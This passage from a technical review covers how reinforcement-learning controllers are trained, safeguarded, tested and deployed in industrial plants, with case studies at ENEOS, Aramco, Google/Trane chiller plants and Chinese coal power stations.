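More detailed simulations would reduce these errors but take more work and computing time. Manufacturers often don't disclose how their boilers' internal controls work, so engineers must infer it. A heating network also combines tanks that change over hours with valves and burners that switch in seconds, which makes the equations slow to solve. Lademann and colleagues chose three-minute steps partly to keep the simulation fast, and did not test whether the steps were short enough to capture everything important.

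Suppose a detailed model takes one minute to simulate a week. Training for 2.5 million three-minute steps, the number Khan and colleagues used for their small water heater, would take about 12 hours. Trying 100 combinations of training settings would take 52 days on one processor. A change to the plant can mean repeating the whole search.

Some plants have no simulator to improve. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that building one can be extremely difficult, which leaves only data from the real system. The paper was an early attempt to list what keeps RL out of practical use. Its nine challenges are learning from little real data, delays, large numbers of variables, safety limits, hidden or changing conditions, conflicting or poorly specified goals, the need to respond quickly, learning from fixed logs, and explaining the policy to operators. Dulac-Arnold, Levine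 and colleagues (2020) designed experiments around these challenges in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms on simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a robot walk, then added versions of eight of the challenges. Combining even mild versions made both algorithms fail quickly. Some of the challenges don't arise at Darmstadt, since a neural network can easily make four decisions in three minutes. But the plant has hidden conditions, conflicting goals and delayed rewards at the same time, and removing one may not help much while the others remain.

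### How much the problem set-up matters

Some poor results come from the way engineers describe the task to the algorithm. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues studied this in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a small helicopter rig in which two motors tilt a beam to a target angle. They kept PPO at its default settings and changed only how they described the task.

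In the original version, the policy directly commanded between −24 and 24 volts, every episode lasted 80 seconds, and the beam always started level and followed the same sequence of targets. The researchers then scaled inputs and outputs to between −1 and 1, varied the targets and starting angles, and ran training as one long episode. Finally, they penalised rapid changes in voltage. The table shows how many steps PPO needed to reach an average error of 4 degrees, and its final error.

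| Set-up | Runs that reached 4° | Steps needed | Final error | Mean voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, simulated | 0 of 10 | – | 6.88° | 2.81 V |
| Original with scaling, simulated | 10 of 10 | 63,000 | 2.91° | 8.78 V |
| All changes, simulated | 10 of 10 | 40,000 | 3.05° | 21.47 V |
| All changes and voltage penalty, simulated | 10 of 10 | 26,000 | 3.08° | 4.29 V |
| All changes and voltage penalty, real rig | 1 of 1 | 200,000 | 3.58° | 3.85 V |

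Scaling the actions was enough to turn complete failure into complete success. A new PPO policy typically tries actions between about -1 and 1. If the actions are in volts, this range hardly moves the beam, but after scaling it covers the motors' full range. An engineer who saw only the first row might have concluded that RL couldn't do the job.

A reward can fail to account for motor wear. Without the penalty, the policy swung between extreme voltages and averaged 21.5 of the available 24 volts. This did no harm in the simulator, where motors never wear out. The penalty reduced the average to 4.3 volts with almost no loss of accuracy. The result in Darmstadt was less favourable, because RL still made many more starts than the rules did in simulation, even though the reward penalised them.

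Schäfer and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the real rig. Training took nearly eight times as many steps as in the simulator, but at a tenth of a second per step the policy reached the target accuracy in under six hours. At one step every three minutes, the same number of steps would take about 417 days. The real test was a single run, and the comparison includes no PID controller, so it shows that RL can learn on this hardware but not that anyone should prefer it.

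### A house where the policy transferred

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) had more success in an occupied house. They first compared algorithms, rewards and control strategies on a simulated generic house, then built a digital twin, a simulator of the house they wanted to heat, and trained policies on it. The best policy ran the real heating during part of a heating season with no further training. It adjusted the heat pump's water temperature and the floor valves, and kept the rooms within their comfort limits.

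Several of the researchers work for Georg Fischer, which is developing the controller as a commercial product. Keeping rooms comfortable is also easier than cutting a bill that rules have already lowered. A heated floor changes temperature slowly, so a wrong action for half an hour may do little harm.

Successful tests on process equipment have mostly been small too. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, practical studies of RL tend to involve PID tuning or only a few variables, most often on connected water tanks. The Darmstadt test is closer to a real plant than most of these.

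### Randomised simulators

If no simulator is exactly right, engineers can train on many that are wrong in different ways. In domain randomisation, the software draws new values for uncertain quantities, such as heat losses, sensor errors or delays, at the start of each episode. The policy then has to work well across the whole range:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

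Here $\xi$ is one set of values and $p(\xi)$ the distribution that the engineers draw it from.

For example, let $y$ be the temperature error, and suppose each control step changes it to $y + bu$, where $u$ is the controller's action and $b$ is the heater's strength. With the rule $u=-ky$, the error after one step is $(1-bk)\,y$. If the simulator always has $b=1$, the best gain is $k=1$, which removes the error in one step. But if the real heater has $b=2.5$, the same gain turns an error of 1 degree into −1.5, then 2.25, so the loop is unstable.

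If $b$ varies evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 during training, the gain with the smallest average squared error after one step is 0.58. On the strong heater, an error of 1 degree becomes −0.45 and then 0.20, so the loop settles. But control is slower if the original simulator was right, because at $b=1$ the error is still 0.42 after one step.

Engineers have to choose carefully how widely to vary the simulator's parameters. The real plant may fall outside ranges that are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide make the policy overly conservative. Engineers also have to know what to vary, because randomising the heater's strength doesn't prepare the policy for a delay that the simulator leaves out.

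*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a first policy for swinging up a pole on a moving cart that worked in simulation but failed in the laboratory. The researchers then ran a sensitivity analysis to find which model parameters were worth randomising, and compared randomisation with a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. A plant could start with the same analysis and concentrate its calibration on the few parameters that most affect the policy's results. In Darmstadt, the parameters that ended up at the limits of their calibration range would be obvious candidates.

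A policy with some memory can outperform a single policy that compromises across all plants, because it can use recent measurements to identify the plant it is controlling. Bloor and colleagues describe PPO controllers that identify unknown parameters in batch processes while optimising production. On the heater, such a policy could make one small change, measure how far the temperature moves, and set its gain accordingly.

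### Learning from plant logs

Offline RL learns from records of the plant's past operation instead of a hand-built simulator. Each record contains the measurements, the action taken, the resulting reward and the next measurements. The algorithm estimates from these records which actions lead to high reward, without trying new actions on the equipment.

Logs contain only the actions somebody took. If the rules always start the boiler at 60 °C, no entry shows the result of waiting until 55 °C. The algorithm can still estimate that result, but there is little data to check the estimate against. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated saving of €10, give or take €0.50, and an untried one €14, give or take €6. An algorithm that picks the higher estimate will choose the untried action, and the actual saving may be much smaller than €14. Many offline methods therefore penalise uncertainty. Subtracting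 the margin of error from each estimate gives €9.50 for the familiar action and €8 for the untried one, so the algorithm chooses the familiar action.

This protects the plant but keeps the policy close to existing practice. Logs from several operators who run a unit differently are more useful than years of data from one fixed rule, because they show the results of different actions in similar conditions.

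Two studies support this approach. Mulayim and colleagues' house controller, which roughly matched MPC, learned this way. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) used logs from coal-fired power units to fit a model of combustion, then trained a policy on both the logs and the model. They report better combustion efficiency, and four large plants in China have adopted the system.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites and lists learning from past data among the main difficulties. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from offline RL in a working data centre. These results show that offline RL can work on real equipment, but showing that it transfers better than a policy trained in a simulator would require testing both on the same plant.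 Darmstadt would suit such a test, and Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline RL there next.

### Cautious learning on the plant

A policy trained in a simulator can also keep learning after installation. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess study in which a policy was trained extensively on an approximate model, then adapted to the true process from batch to batch. The policy outperformed an MPC controller that used a nonlinear model. With this approach, the simulator can be inexact as long as the policy trained in it is safe enough to run at first.

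A controller that learns on real equipment still needs limits on its experiments. A fallback to the old settings, like the one in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, acts only after results have become bad. A safety layer checks each action before it reaches the equipment and replaces any forbidden action with a permitted one. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) found that such a layer allowed safe training on a real home energy system, provided that its description of the limits was accurate.

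That condition brings back some of the modelling problem. Suppose a tank must stay above 45 °C and is now at 49 °C. If the safety layer assumes that the tank cools by 2 °C an hour, it will let the policy leave the heater off for two hours. If the tank actually cools by 4 °C an hour, it will be at 41 °C by then. Engineers can add a margin or check the temperature more often. A safety layer also needs to model only a few limits, which is much less than a full simulator must model.

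Learning on the plant also suits equipment that changes, because the policy can adapt without waiting for someone to recalibrate a simulator. RL can track these changes without controlling the plant directly. Bloor and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Li in which RL keeps updating the model inside an MPC controller as a catalyst loses activity, while MPC still chooses the actions.

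## Testing a learned controller on a running plant

Some faults appear only on real equipment, so a plant eventually has to test a learned controller during production. Engineers limit the risk by handing over control gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a typical sequence that starts with recorded scenarios, simulator stress tests and replay. The policy then runs alongside the production controller without controlling anything, and later takes over a limited part of the work. It gets full control only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the production controller. A plant with operators can add a stage in which the policy advises them before it acts by itself. Yokogawa (2022) followed a similar sequence at a Japanese chemical plant. It tested its controller on past data, then on live data with veteran operators judging the results,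 and then in closed loop with the existing interlocks in place.

The table applies this sequence to the hot-water tank. The numbers are an illustration, and each plant would set its own.

| Stage | Before going further, the team shows that | The project goes back if |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on recorded data | the policy recommends only permitted setpoints, even in past upsets | one faulty reading causes a large change in the setpoint |
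| Silent running, 4 weeks | every decision arrives on time, and engineers can explain each disagreement of more than 5 °C with the old controller | the policy depends on a measurement that often drops out |
| Advisory mode, 4 weeks | the tank's temperature follows the simulator's prediction to within 2 °C | operators reject advice for reasons missing from the policy's inputs |
| Closed loop, setpoint 68–72 °C | fallback works in a deliberate test, and temperature control is no worse than before | the interlock trips, or fallback takes over more than once a week |
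| Closed loop, setpoint 60–75 °C | a fair trial finds a saving worth the upkeep | the saving disappears when demand or prices change |

How much testing the team has to repeat depends on the cause. If the policy lacks an input it needs, the team has to retrain it and start again with replay. If two limits conflict, the team may only need to correct a setting and run the controller silently for another week.

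### From recorded data to advice

In a replay, the software feeds old measurements to the controller and logs what the controller would have done. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes such a test on recorded production batches. At each step, the controller recommends an action, and its model predicts the next state under that action. The replay then moves to the next recorded state, whatever the controller recommended.

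In a replay, the effects of the learned controller's advice never accumulate, because each step starts from the conditions the old controller produced. Suppose the learned controller would leave a tank's heater off all afternoon. The tank would run out of hot water by five o'clock, but the old controller kept it warm, so every hour of the replay starts with warm water and the advice can look sensible at each step. The predictions also come from the learned controller's own model, whose errors may make the advice look better than it is. Replay can catch forbidden actions and odd reactions to bad data, but it gives a poor estimate of savings.

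Accurate predictions on old data can be misleading too. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes live tests by Google and Trane, a building-controls company, at two chiller plants. The team trained its networks on less than a year of data from operation under fixed rules, which had repeated many of the same actions. The networks predicted well, but their predictions depended little on the actions, so they were useless for choosing between actions. The team caught this with a few dozen checks based on engineering knowledge. One check changed the number of chillers from two to one at low load, with everything else the same, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. The average score on these checks became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

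CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies, recommends testing the policy on separate equipment before connecting it to the plant. The tests should progress to hardware in the loop, where real control hardware runs against a simulated process. They can reveal a delay or an incompatible data format without putting production at risk.

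Silent running, or shadow mode, then tests the learned controller on live data while the old controller still runs the plant. It shows whether measurements arrive in time and what happens when one is missing. At the chiller plants, the team found stuck sensors, sudden jumps in readings, and readings in different units from their limits. The team also regularly compared the learned controller with the old rules, which exposed errors in the learned controller's limits. Several times, the rules took an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it.

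In advisory mode, the policy affects the process for the first time, because operators enter some of its recommendations. The log should include the recommendations they reject and their reasons. Operators will mostly enter advice that looks reasonable, so results from accepted advice are weak evidence about the rest. This stage also takes a lot of work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators at Google's data centres learned some new practices from an advisory system but found that following it took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system act directly, within deliberately narrow limits that gave up some of the savings.

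Engineers should widen one limit at a time. If they extend the tank's setpoint range and double its permitted rate of change on the same day, and the temperature then swings, they won't know which change caused it.

### Action limits, filters and fallback

The simplest protection is to limit what the policy can command. The PLC might accept tank setpoints only between 68 and 72 °C and change them by at most 1 °C every ten minutes. If the policy outputs 80 °C, the PLC gradually moves the setpoint to 72 °C. The simulator should include both limits during training, because a policy trained to make sudden corrections may oscillate when the PLC slows them down.

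Software can guarantee limits on actions because it can check each command before sending it. Limits on measurements are harder to guarantee, because measurements also depend on weather, demand and equipment. The chiller controller guaranteed its 59 limits on actions and used predictions for its 24 limits on measurements.

A safety filter makes those predictions. In the chiller controller, ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, an action stayed on the list only if

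$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ the spread among the networks and $\alpha$ a safety margin, which the team set to 1. Suppose the tank must stay below 80 °C. An action with a predicted maximum of 78 ± 1 °C passes, but one with 79 ± 2 °C fails, even though its average prediction is below the limit. The controller then chose from the remaining actions, mostly by lowest predicted energy use.

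This margin is modest. If prediction errors are normally distributed and $\sigma$ measures them correctly, an action right at the edge will break the limit about one time in six. The networks can also agree and all be wrong, especially in conditions missing from their data. For this reason, Gamble and Gao describe a second check. After Google's cloud system filtered the actions, the local control system compared them with its own limits before using them.

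At the chiller plants, some combinations of limits left the filter with no action to permit, and the building's old rules took over. They also took over if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Staff could switch the learned controller off at any time, and Trane then had to turn it back on manually. The fallback used by Lademann and colleagues ended automatically. An automatic return means the learned controller loses less running time, but a policy with a persistent fault can then cause the same violation repeatedly.

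Switching from the learned policy to the old PID loop can upset the process. Suppose the policy has the tank's heater at 2 kW when the PID loop takes over, but the loop's integral term still holds a value that produces 5 kW. The heater then jumps by 3 kW. Control systems avoid this by setting the integral term so that the loop's first output equals the policy's last command, a method called bumpless transfer. The fallback also needs to start early enough for the PID loop to bring the process back under control. Engineers can test the fallback by disconnecting the policy, first in steady operation and then during a load change.

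### What IEC 61511 requires

Fallback can't help if the heater's relay has welded shut, because neither controller can then turn the heater off. In Khan and colleagues' small tank, full power would heat the water from 80 to 90 °C in about 46 minutes. The 90 °C interlock therefore needs its own thermometer and its own switch.

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) exempts a plant's ordinary control system if that system is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. The two systems may exchange information. If a device's failure would both disrupt control and require the safety system to act, they may share it only when an analysis finds the overall risk acceptable. For example, if the tank's controller and interlock share a thermometer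 that sticks at 60 °C, the controller keeps heating and the interlock never trips.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) applies the separation to sensors, valves, logic and wiring. Some plants use entirely separate systems, some connect them through a network, and a few run control and protection in the same logic unit, which makes independence harder to demonstrate. Separation is also practical, according to the association, because engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. The chiller controller retrained every day. Few plants could repeat a safety assessment that often, so the safety case must not depend on the policy.

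The standard also limits how much protection a plant can attribute to ordinary control. The first edition keeps the risk reduction factor of such a layer below 10, so the plant must assume it stops fewer than nine in ten dangerous events. The second edition, from 2016, also limits the number of layers. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), if a control failure starts the dangerous sequence, the plant can count at most one other control layer as protection. That layer must be independent, which rules out even a backup controller on permanent standby. Old rules running on the same computer as the policy would therefore keep production going but add little or nothing to the safety calculation.

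A learned controller can make a dangerous event more likely, even if the interlock is unchanged, by making the interlock act more often. Under the IEC standard, plants can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. At that rate, with a safety function that reduces risk by a factor of 100, the dangerous event would happen about once in 1,100 years. If the learned controller pushed the process to the interlock once a year, the event would happen about once in 100 years with the same safety function. The standard's second edition requires plants to identify changes that affect the safety system, such as a redesign of the control system. Installing a learned controller should therefore prompt a review of how often the interlocks will have to act.

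Standards written for AI are less settled. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) offers guidance rather than requirements. It covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. In April 2026 ISO/IEC finished collecting comments on a draft of application examples for a specification with the same title. For now, conventional protection around the policy is much easier to justify than a policy inside the safety system. CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

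### What formal guarantees cover

Some methods promise that a policy will respect a limit with a stated probability. In the PC-Gym paper, Bloor and colleagues write such a limit as

$$\mathbb{P}\left[g(X_t) \le 0\right] \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $g(X_t)\le 0$ means that the process is within its limit at time $t$. The condition explicitly allows violations with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1% at each decision and the controller decides every three minutes, the guarantee permits an average of almost five violations a day. A limit on the probability of any violation during the whole day would be much stricter.

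*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) addresses whether to deploy a policy once it has been trained. It searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, concentrating its tests where uncertainty most affects the decision. It then calculates a cautious bound on the risk and returns one of three answers: deploy, abstain or reject. Unless the policy is approved, a PID or MPC controller keeps running the plant. This caution makes sense because wrongly approving a policy can cause a safety violation, while abstaining only forgoes the performance the policy might have added.

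The guarantee applies only to a specified distribution of operating stresses, so it doesn't cover a new feed or a sticking valve unless they were included. Stability proofs are limited in a similar way, because they apply only to the process model used in the proof. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that explicit guarantees for hard limits still need significant research.

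Even a long test without violations sets only a loose upper limit on their rate. As a rule of thumb, if there are no violations in $n$ independent hours, the rate is below $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre with no violations. That is a good record for a learned controller, but it is still compatible with up to 13 violations a year. Showing a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour this way would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

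### Measuring the gain

In a before-and-after comparison, gains from a mild winter or a cleaned heat exchanger can look like gains from the new controller. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency improved by about 30% compared with performance before AI control. Some of that improvement may have come from other changes at the sites over that period.

The later chiller trials were more careful. At each site, the team alternated daily between the old rules and the learned controller for three months, discarding the first two hours after each switch. It grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, which makes the savings of 9% and 13% more convincing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)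 still treats the trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad and lasting use.

Sorting results by operating conditions matters even when the controllers alternate. Suppose the old controller uses 100 kWh per hour in mild weather and 200 in hot weather, and the new one saves 5% in both. If the old one runs in hot weather 60% of the time and the new one 40%, they average 160 and 133 kWh per hour, so the saving looks like 17% instead of 5%. In a process plant, operators would also sort results by feed and product grade, and might measure energy per tonne of saleable product.

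Some adjustments introduce their own errors. Engineers shouldn't sort results by a quantity that the controller changes, such as the tank's temperature, because that can remove part of the real effect. They should count hours in fallback as part of the learned controller's result; otherwise, a policy that falls back whenever conditions are hard will look better than it is. If one controller empties the hot-water tank before a midnight handover, the cost of refilling it counts against the next controller, so the trial should put a price on the stored heat at each handover or use longer turns.

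The next question is how long the trial must last. As a worked illustration, suppose the data are hourly and neighbouring hours have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, since a cold or busy hour usually follows another one. The 72 hours that each controller ran in Darmstadt would then contain about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 72 \times \frac{0.1}{1.9} \approx 4$$

independent observations. Now suppose that hourly costs have a standard deviation of 5% and the plant wants to detect a change of 3%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each controller needs

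$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.84 \times \left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^2 \approx 44$$

independent observations, where $\sigma$ is the spread and $\delta$ the change. At 19 hours per observation, that is about 35 days for each controller. Three days each could reliably detect only a difference of about 10%.

The 35-day estimate is for running each controller in one unbroken block. If the controllers alternate daily, slow swings in weather and demand affect both similarly and largely cancel out. About 13 days each would then be enough, under the same assumptions and with two hours of data discarded after each handover. Fourteen would be better, because each controller would run twice on every day of the week. If adjusting for load and weather also reduces the spread from 5% to 3%, the number of observations needed falls from 44 to 16. A plant with strong seasons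 still needs a longer trial, because performance over four weeks in spring is a poor guide to performance in August.

### How failures appear

A valve that keeps opening and closing is often the earliest sign of trouble. Engineers can compare how many times per hour it reverses under the learned controller and under the old one. If it oscillates under both, the likely cause is a sticking valve or a disturbance from another loop. If it settles under the old controller, the learned controller is the more likely cause. A stricter limit on how fast the valve can move may only slow the oscillation, because it delays each correction. Retraining the controller with a penalty on valve movement addresses the cause more directly.

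Actions that stay at a limit are harder to interpret. If the policy keeps the tank's setpoint at its 72 °C limit for most of the week, the limit may be too tight, and a setpoint just beyond it may cost less. The policy may also be exploiting a simulator error that understates the cost of hot water. Before widening the range, an operator can hold the setpoint at 73 °C for a few days and check whether the cost changes as predicted.

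A good average can hide frequent fallbacks. A policy might save 6% over a month and still hand over to the fallback controller every Monday morning, when demand rises fastest. The log should record the time and cause of every fallback. If the filter often finds no permitted action, the limits probably conflict. If missing data causes most fallbacks, retraining won't help until someone repairs the connection.

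The hardest failure to notice is a saving that disappears after the feed, the weather or a sensor changes. The chiller controller saved more in cool weather and at low load than near full capacity, so a smaller saving in summer didn't necessarily mean a fault. It had also learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that read 2 °F too high, by setting 47 °F to get 45 °F water. If a technician had corrected the sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F above the limit until the controller adapted.

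After changes like these, operators should return the policy to narrow limits, or to silent running if its inputs have changed. They can also run the old controller for a day or two each month. This gives up a little of the saving but keeps the baseline current and shows that the fallback still works.

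## Learned controllers in production plants

Few companies are publicly known to have taken a learned controller through all these stages and kept it in use. The best-documented case is a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Since 2022, an RL policy from Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, has controlled two valves on one of the plant's distillation columns.

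### The butadiene column

Distillation separates liquids by boiling point. Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the distillation column needs steady heat and a steady liquid level to purify it. Both waste heat and steam heat the column. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

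In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that earlier attempts to automate these valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC, which usually means MPC) failed. They describe those attempts only briefly, so it is unclear whether a better selector scheme or a new MPC model would have worked.

Work on the learned controller began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information, trained the controller on it, and checked the controller against recorded and live data. Engineers trained it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or if its energy saving was unclear. The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored.

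The policy began controlling the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-spec product. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. The run also depended on people not intervening. One staff member remembers several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

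After a maintenance shutdown, a more stable version of the policy went into service in April 2022. ENEOS formally adopted the technology in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, said that it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. That is a long record for RL, but it is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75 such problems a year.

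The policy also changed during the four years. Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. That is hard to reconcile with the new version of April 2022, unless the old one still worked and the engineers had a better one. The plant's staff were later working on another version, which they wanted to keep within about 2% of the target level, compared with 5% for the current one.

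### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm in 2018. They first applied it to a simulated vinyl acetate plant. In 2019 they tested it on a training rig with three water tanks, and in 2020 on a simulator of an entire plant.

Dynamic policy programming changes a policy gradually. Each update multiplies the old probability of an action by a factor that depends on how good the action looks:

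$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$ over the average action in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose two valve movements are equally likely under the policy and have advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. With $\eta=0.5$, the update changes their probabilities to 62% and 38%. A few misleading simulation results therefore can't completely change the policy at once.

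"Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones it has already tried, so it can learn from fewer trials. "Factorial" means that the policy handles each manipulated variable separately. With five possible movements per valve, two valves have 25 combinations, but ten valves have almost 9.8 million. Choosing each of the ten movements separately requires only 50 scores. Separate handling makes little difference on the ENEOS column but matters on a larger unit.

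Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, considers reward design the key to the method. The reward has to encode what process engineers know about controlling the unit, so the learned controller still requires a good deal of human design.

### What the 40% measures

Yokogawa reports that the controller cut steam use and the related CO₂ emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam that the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column consumes. ENEOS and Yokogawa don't give the quantities in tonnes, but if the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 2 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 2 tonnes would save 0.8 tonnes, or 8% of the total.

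Some of the saving may come from automation in general. An operator who adjusts the valves every 15 minutes has to leave a margin for changes between adjustments. Plant staff also point out that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time. Any automatic controller that could control the column might have removed these disadvantages.

The result is good evidence that RL can take over a task that operators did by hand and that the plant's existing methods couldn't automate, but it is not evidence that RL would beat a working PID loop or MPC, and ENEOS doesn't suggest it would. Sakura said the company "did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well". The company looked instead for a process with frequent operator actions, useful data and a real effect on quality and energy use.

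### Several learned controllers at a gas plant

Yokogawa's next large project covers more equipment. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated FKDPP controllers at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. They directly control acid gas removal, which takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so the plant can reuse it.

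The engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, assessed them, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. They expanded the controlled area in three phases until it included the core of the process. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by around 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often.

The reductions in amine circulation, steam and electricity may largely be the same saving measured three times, because a plant that circulates less amine needs less steam to regenerate it and less electricity to pump it. Operators often circulate more amine than necessary so that the gas stays within specification when conditions change. A simple rule that adjusts circulation to the gas flow might achieve part of the same reduction if the plant doesn't already have one.

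Yokogawa does not state the baseline or the length of the comparison, and the detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. The drop in manual interventions suggests that operators had been controlling the unit partly by hand. Aramco has PID loops and MPC at many of its plants, so it should be able to say how the unit was controlled before. If the unit was under automatic control, a full evaluation would be better evidence than the ENEOS case on whether RL can improve on automatic control.

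### Chiller plants with a working rule

The clearest published example of reinforcement learning beating a working automatic controller is a pair of chiller-plant trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports energy savings of 9% and 13% over tuned rules at two plants, one serving a university and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose values for 12 actions, including water temperatures and which equipment to run. It kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did.

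Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. In some conditions, the learned controller did this more than the rules did, which sent colder water to the chillers' condensers. The towers used more electricity, but the chillers' use fell by a larger amount.

Hand-written logic still made one of the largest decisions, how many chillers to run. A chiller that had switched on or off could not switch again for two hours, but the neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote a heuristic for this decision. The learned part of the controller chose the other settings, and the savings came from the two together.

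The trials also took a great deal of work. The paper covers two chiller plants and has 36 authors, who found that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm worked without significant changes. They wrote that wider use would require much less engineering at each new site. The trials lasted three months, so they don't show whether a building would keep the controller for years.

The method came from Google's own data centres, where an earlier version already controlled the cooling directly. That version's gain of about 30% is harder to interpret because it comes from a before-and-after comparison.

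*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes another cooling system, in Canada. The telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research organisation, launched a model-based RL system to control cooling in rooms that house network equipment. Cooling uses about 40% of the energy at these sites, so even a small percentage saving would matter.

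### Recommendations in coal power stations

*DeepThermal* recommends settings for coal, air and other boiler inputs to operators, who make the changes themselves. It doesn't control the boiler, but it is often counted among deployments of learned controllers because four coal-fired power stations in China have installed it. Zhan and colleagues describe a screen that shows the current value of each setting with the recommended value below it, coloured by how far apart the two are.

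The system used more than 800 sensors and covered about 100 control variables, which the researchers combined into 30 to 50 actions. No operator could work out the best combination of so many settings by hand, so operators have an obvious use for advice. The researchers planned to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment aged.

They tested the recommendations by comparing combustion efficiency before and after operators followed them. The published results cover six tests at two power stations, at loads between 200 and 310 MW. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and one lasted about two hours. The largest efficiency gain in each test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points over the starting value. The researchers estimate that improving combustion by 0.5% saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

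Reporting the highest value in each test makes the gain look larger. If efficiency fluctuates around an unchanged average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings will be about 0.3 points above that average. Other measurements do suggest a real effect. In one test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But tests of an hour or two cannot show whether the gain lasts through different coal, weather and shifts.

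### Imubit and Project Bonsai

Imubit, which sells RL control to refineries and other plants, makes by far the largest claim. In *Myth busters*, Buenemann, a product marketing manager at the company, reports that more than 100 of its controllers are running in closed loop in refining, chemicals, cement and mining. She names no plants and gives no baselines or savings, so the number can't be combined with results from other cases.

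Imubit first trains a neural network to predict how a unit behaves, using the unit's operating history and advice from process engineers. A second network, the controller, then learns to control the first through millions of simulations. Noise is added during training so that the controller also trains on slight variations of past conditions. Once installed, the controller sends new values to the existing APC or DCS every minute, within limits set by the plant's engineers. In plants where it sends them to MPC, the MPC stays in place beneath the RL controller.

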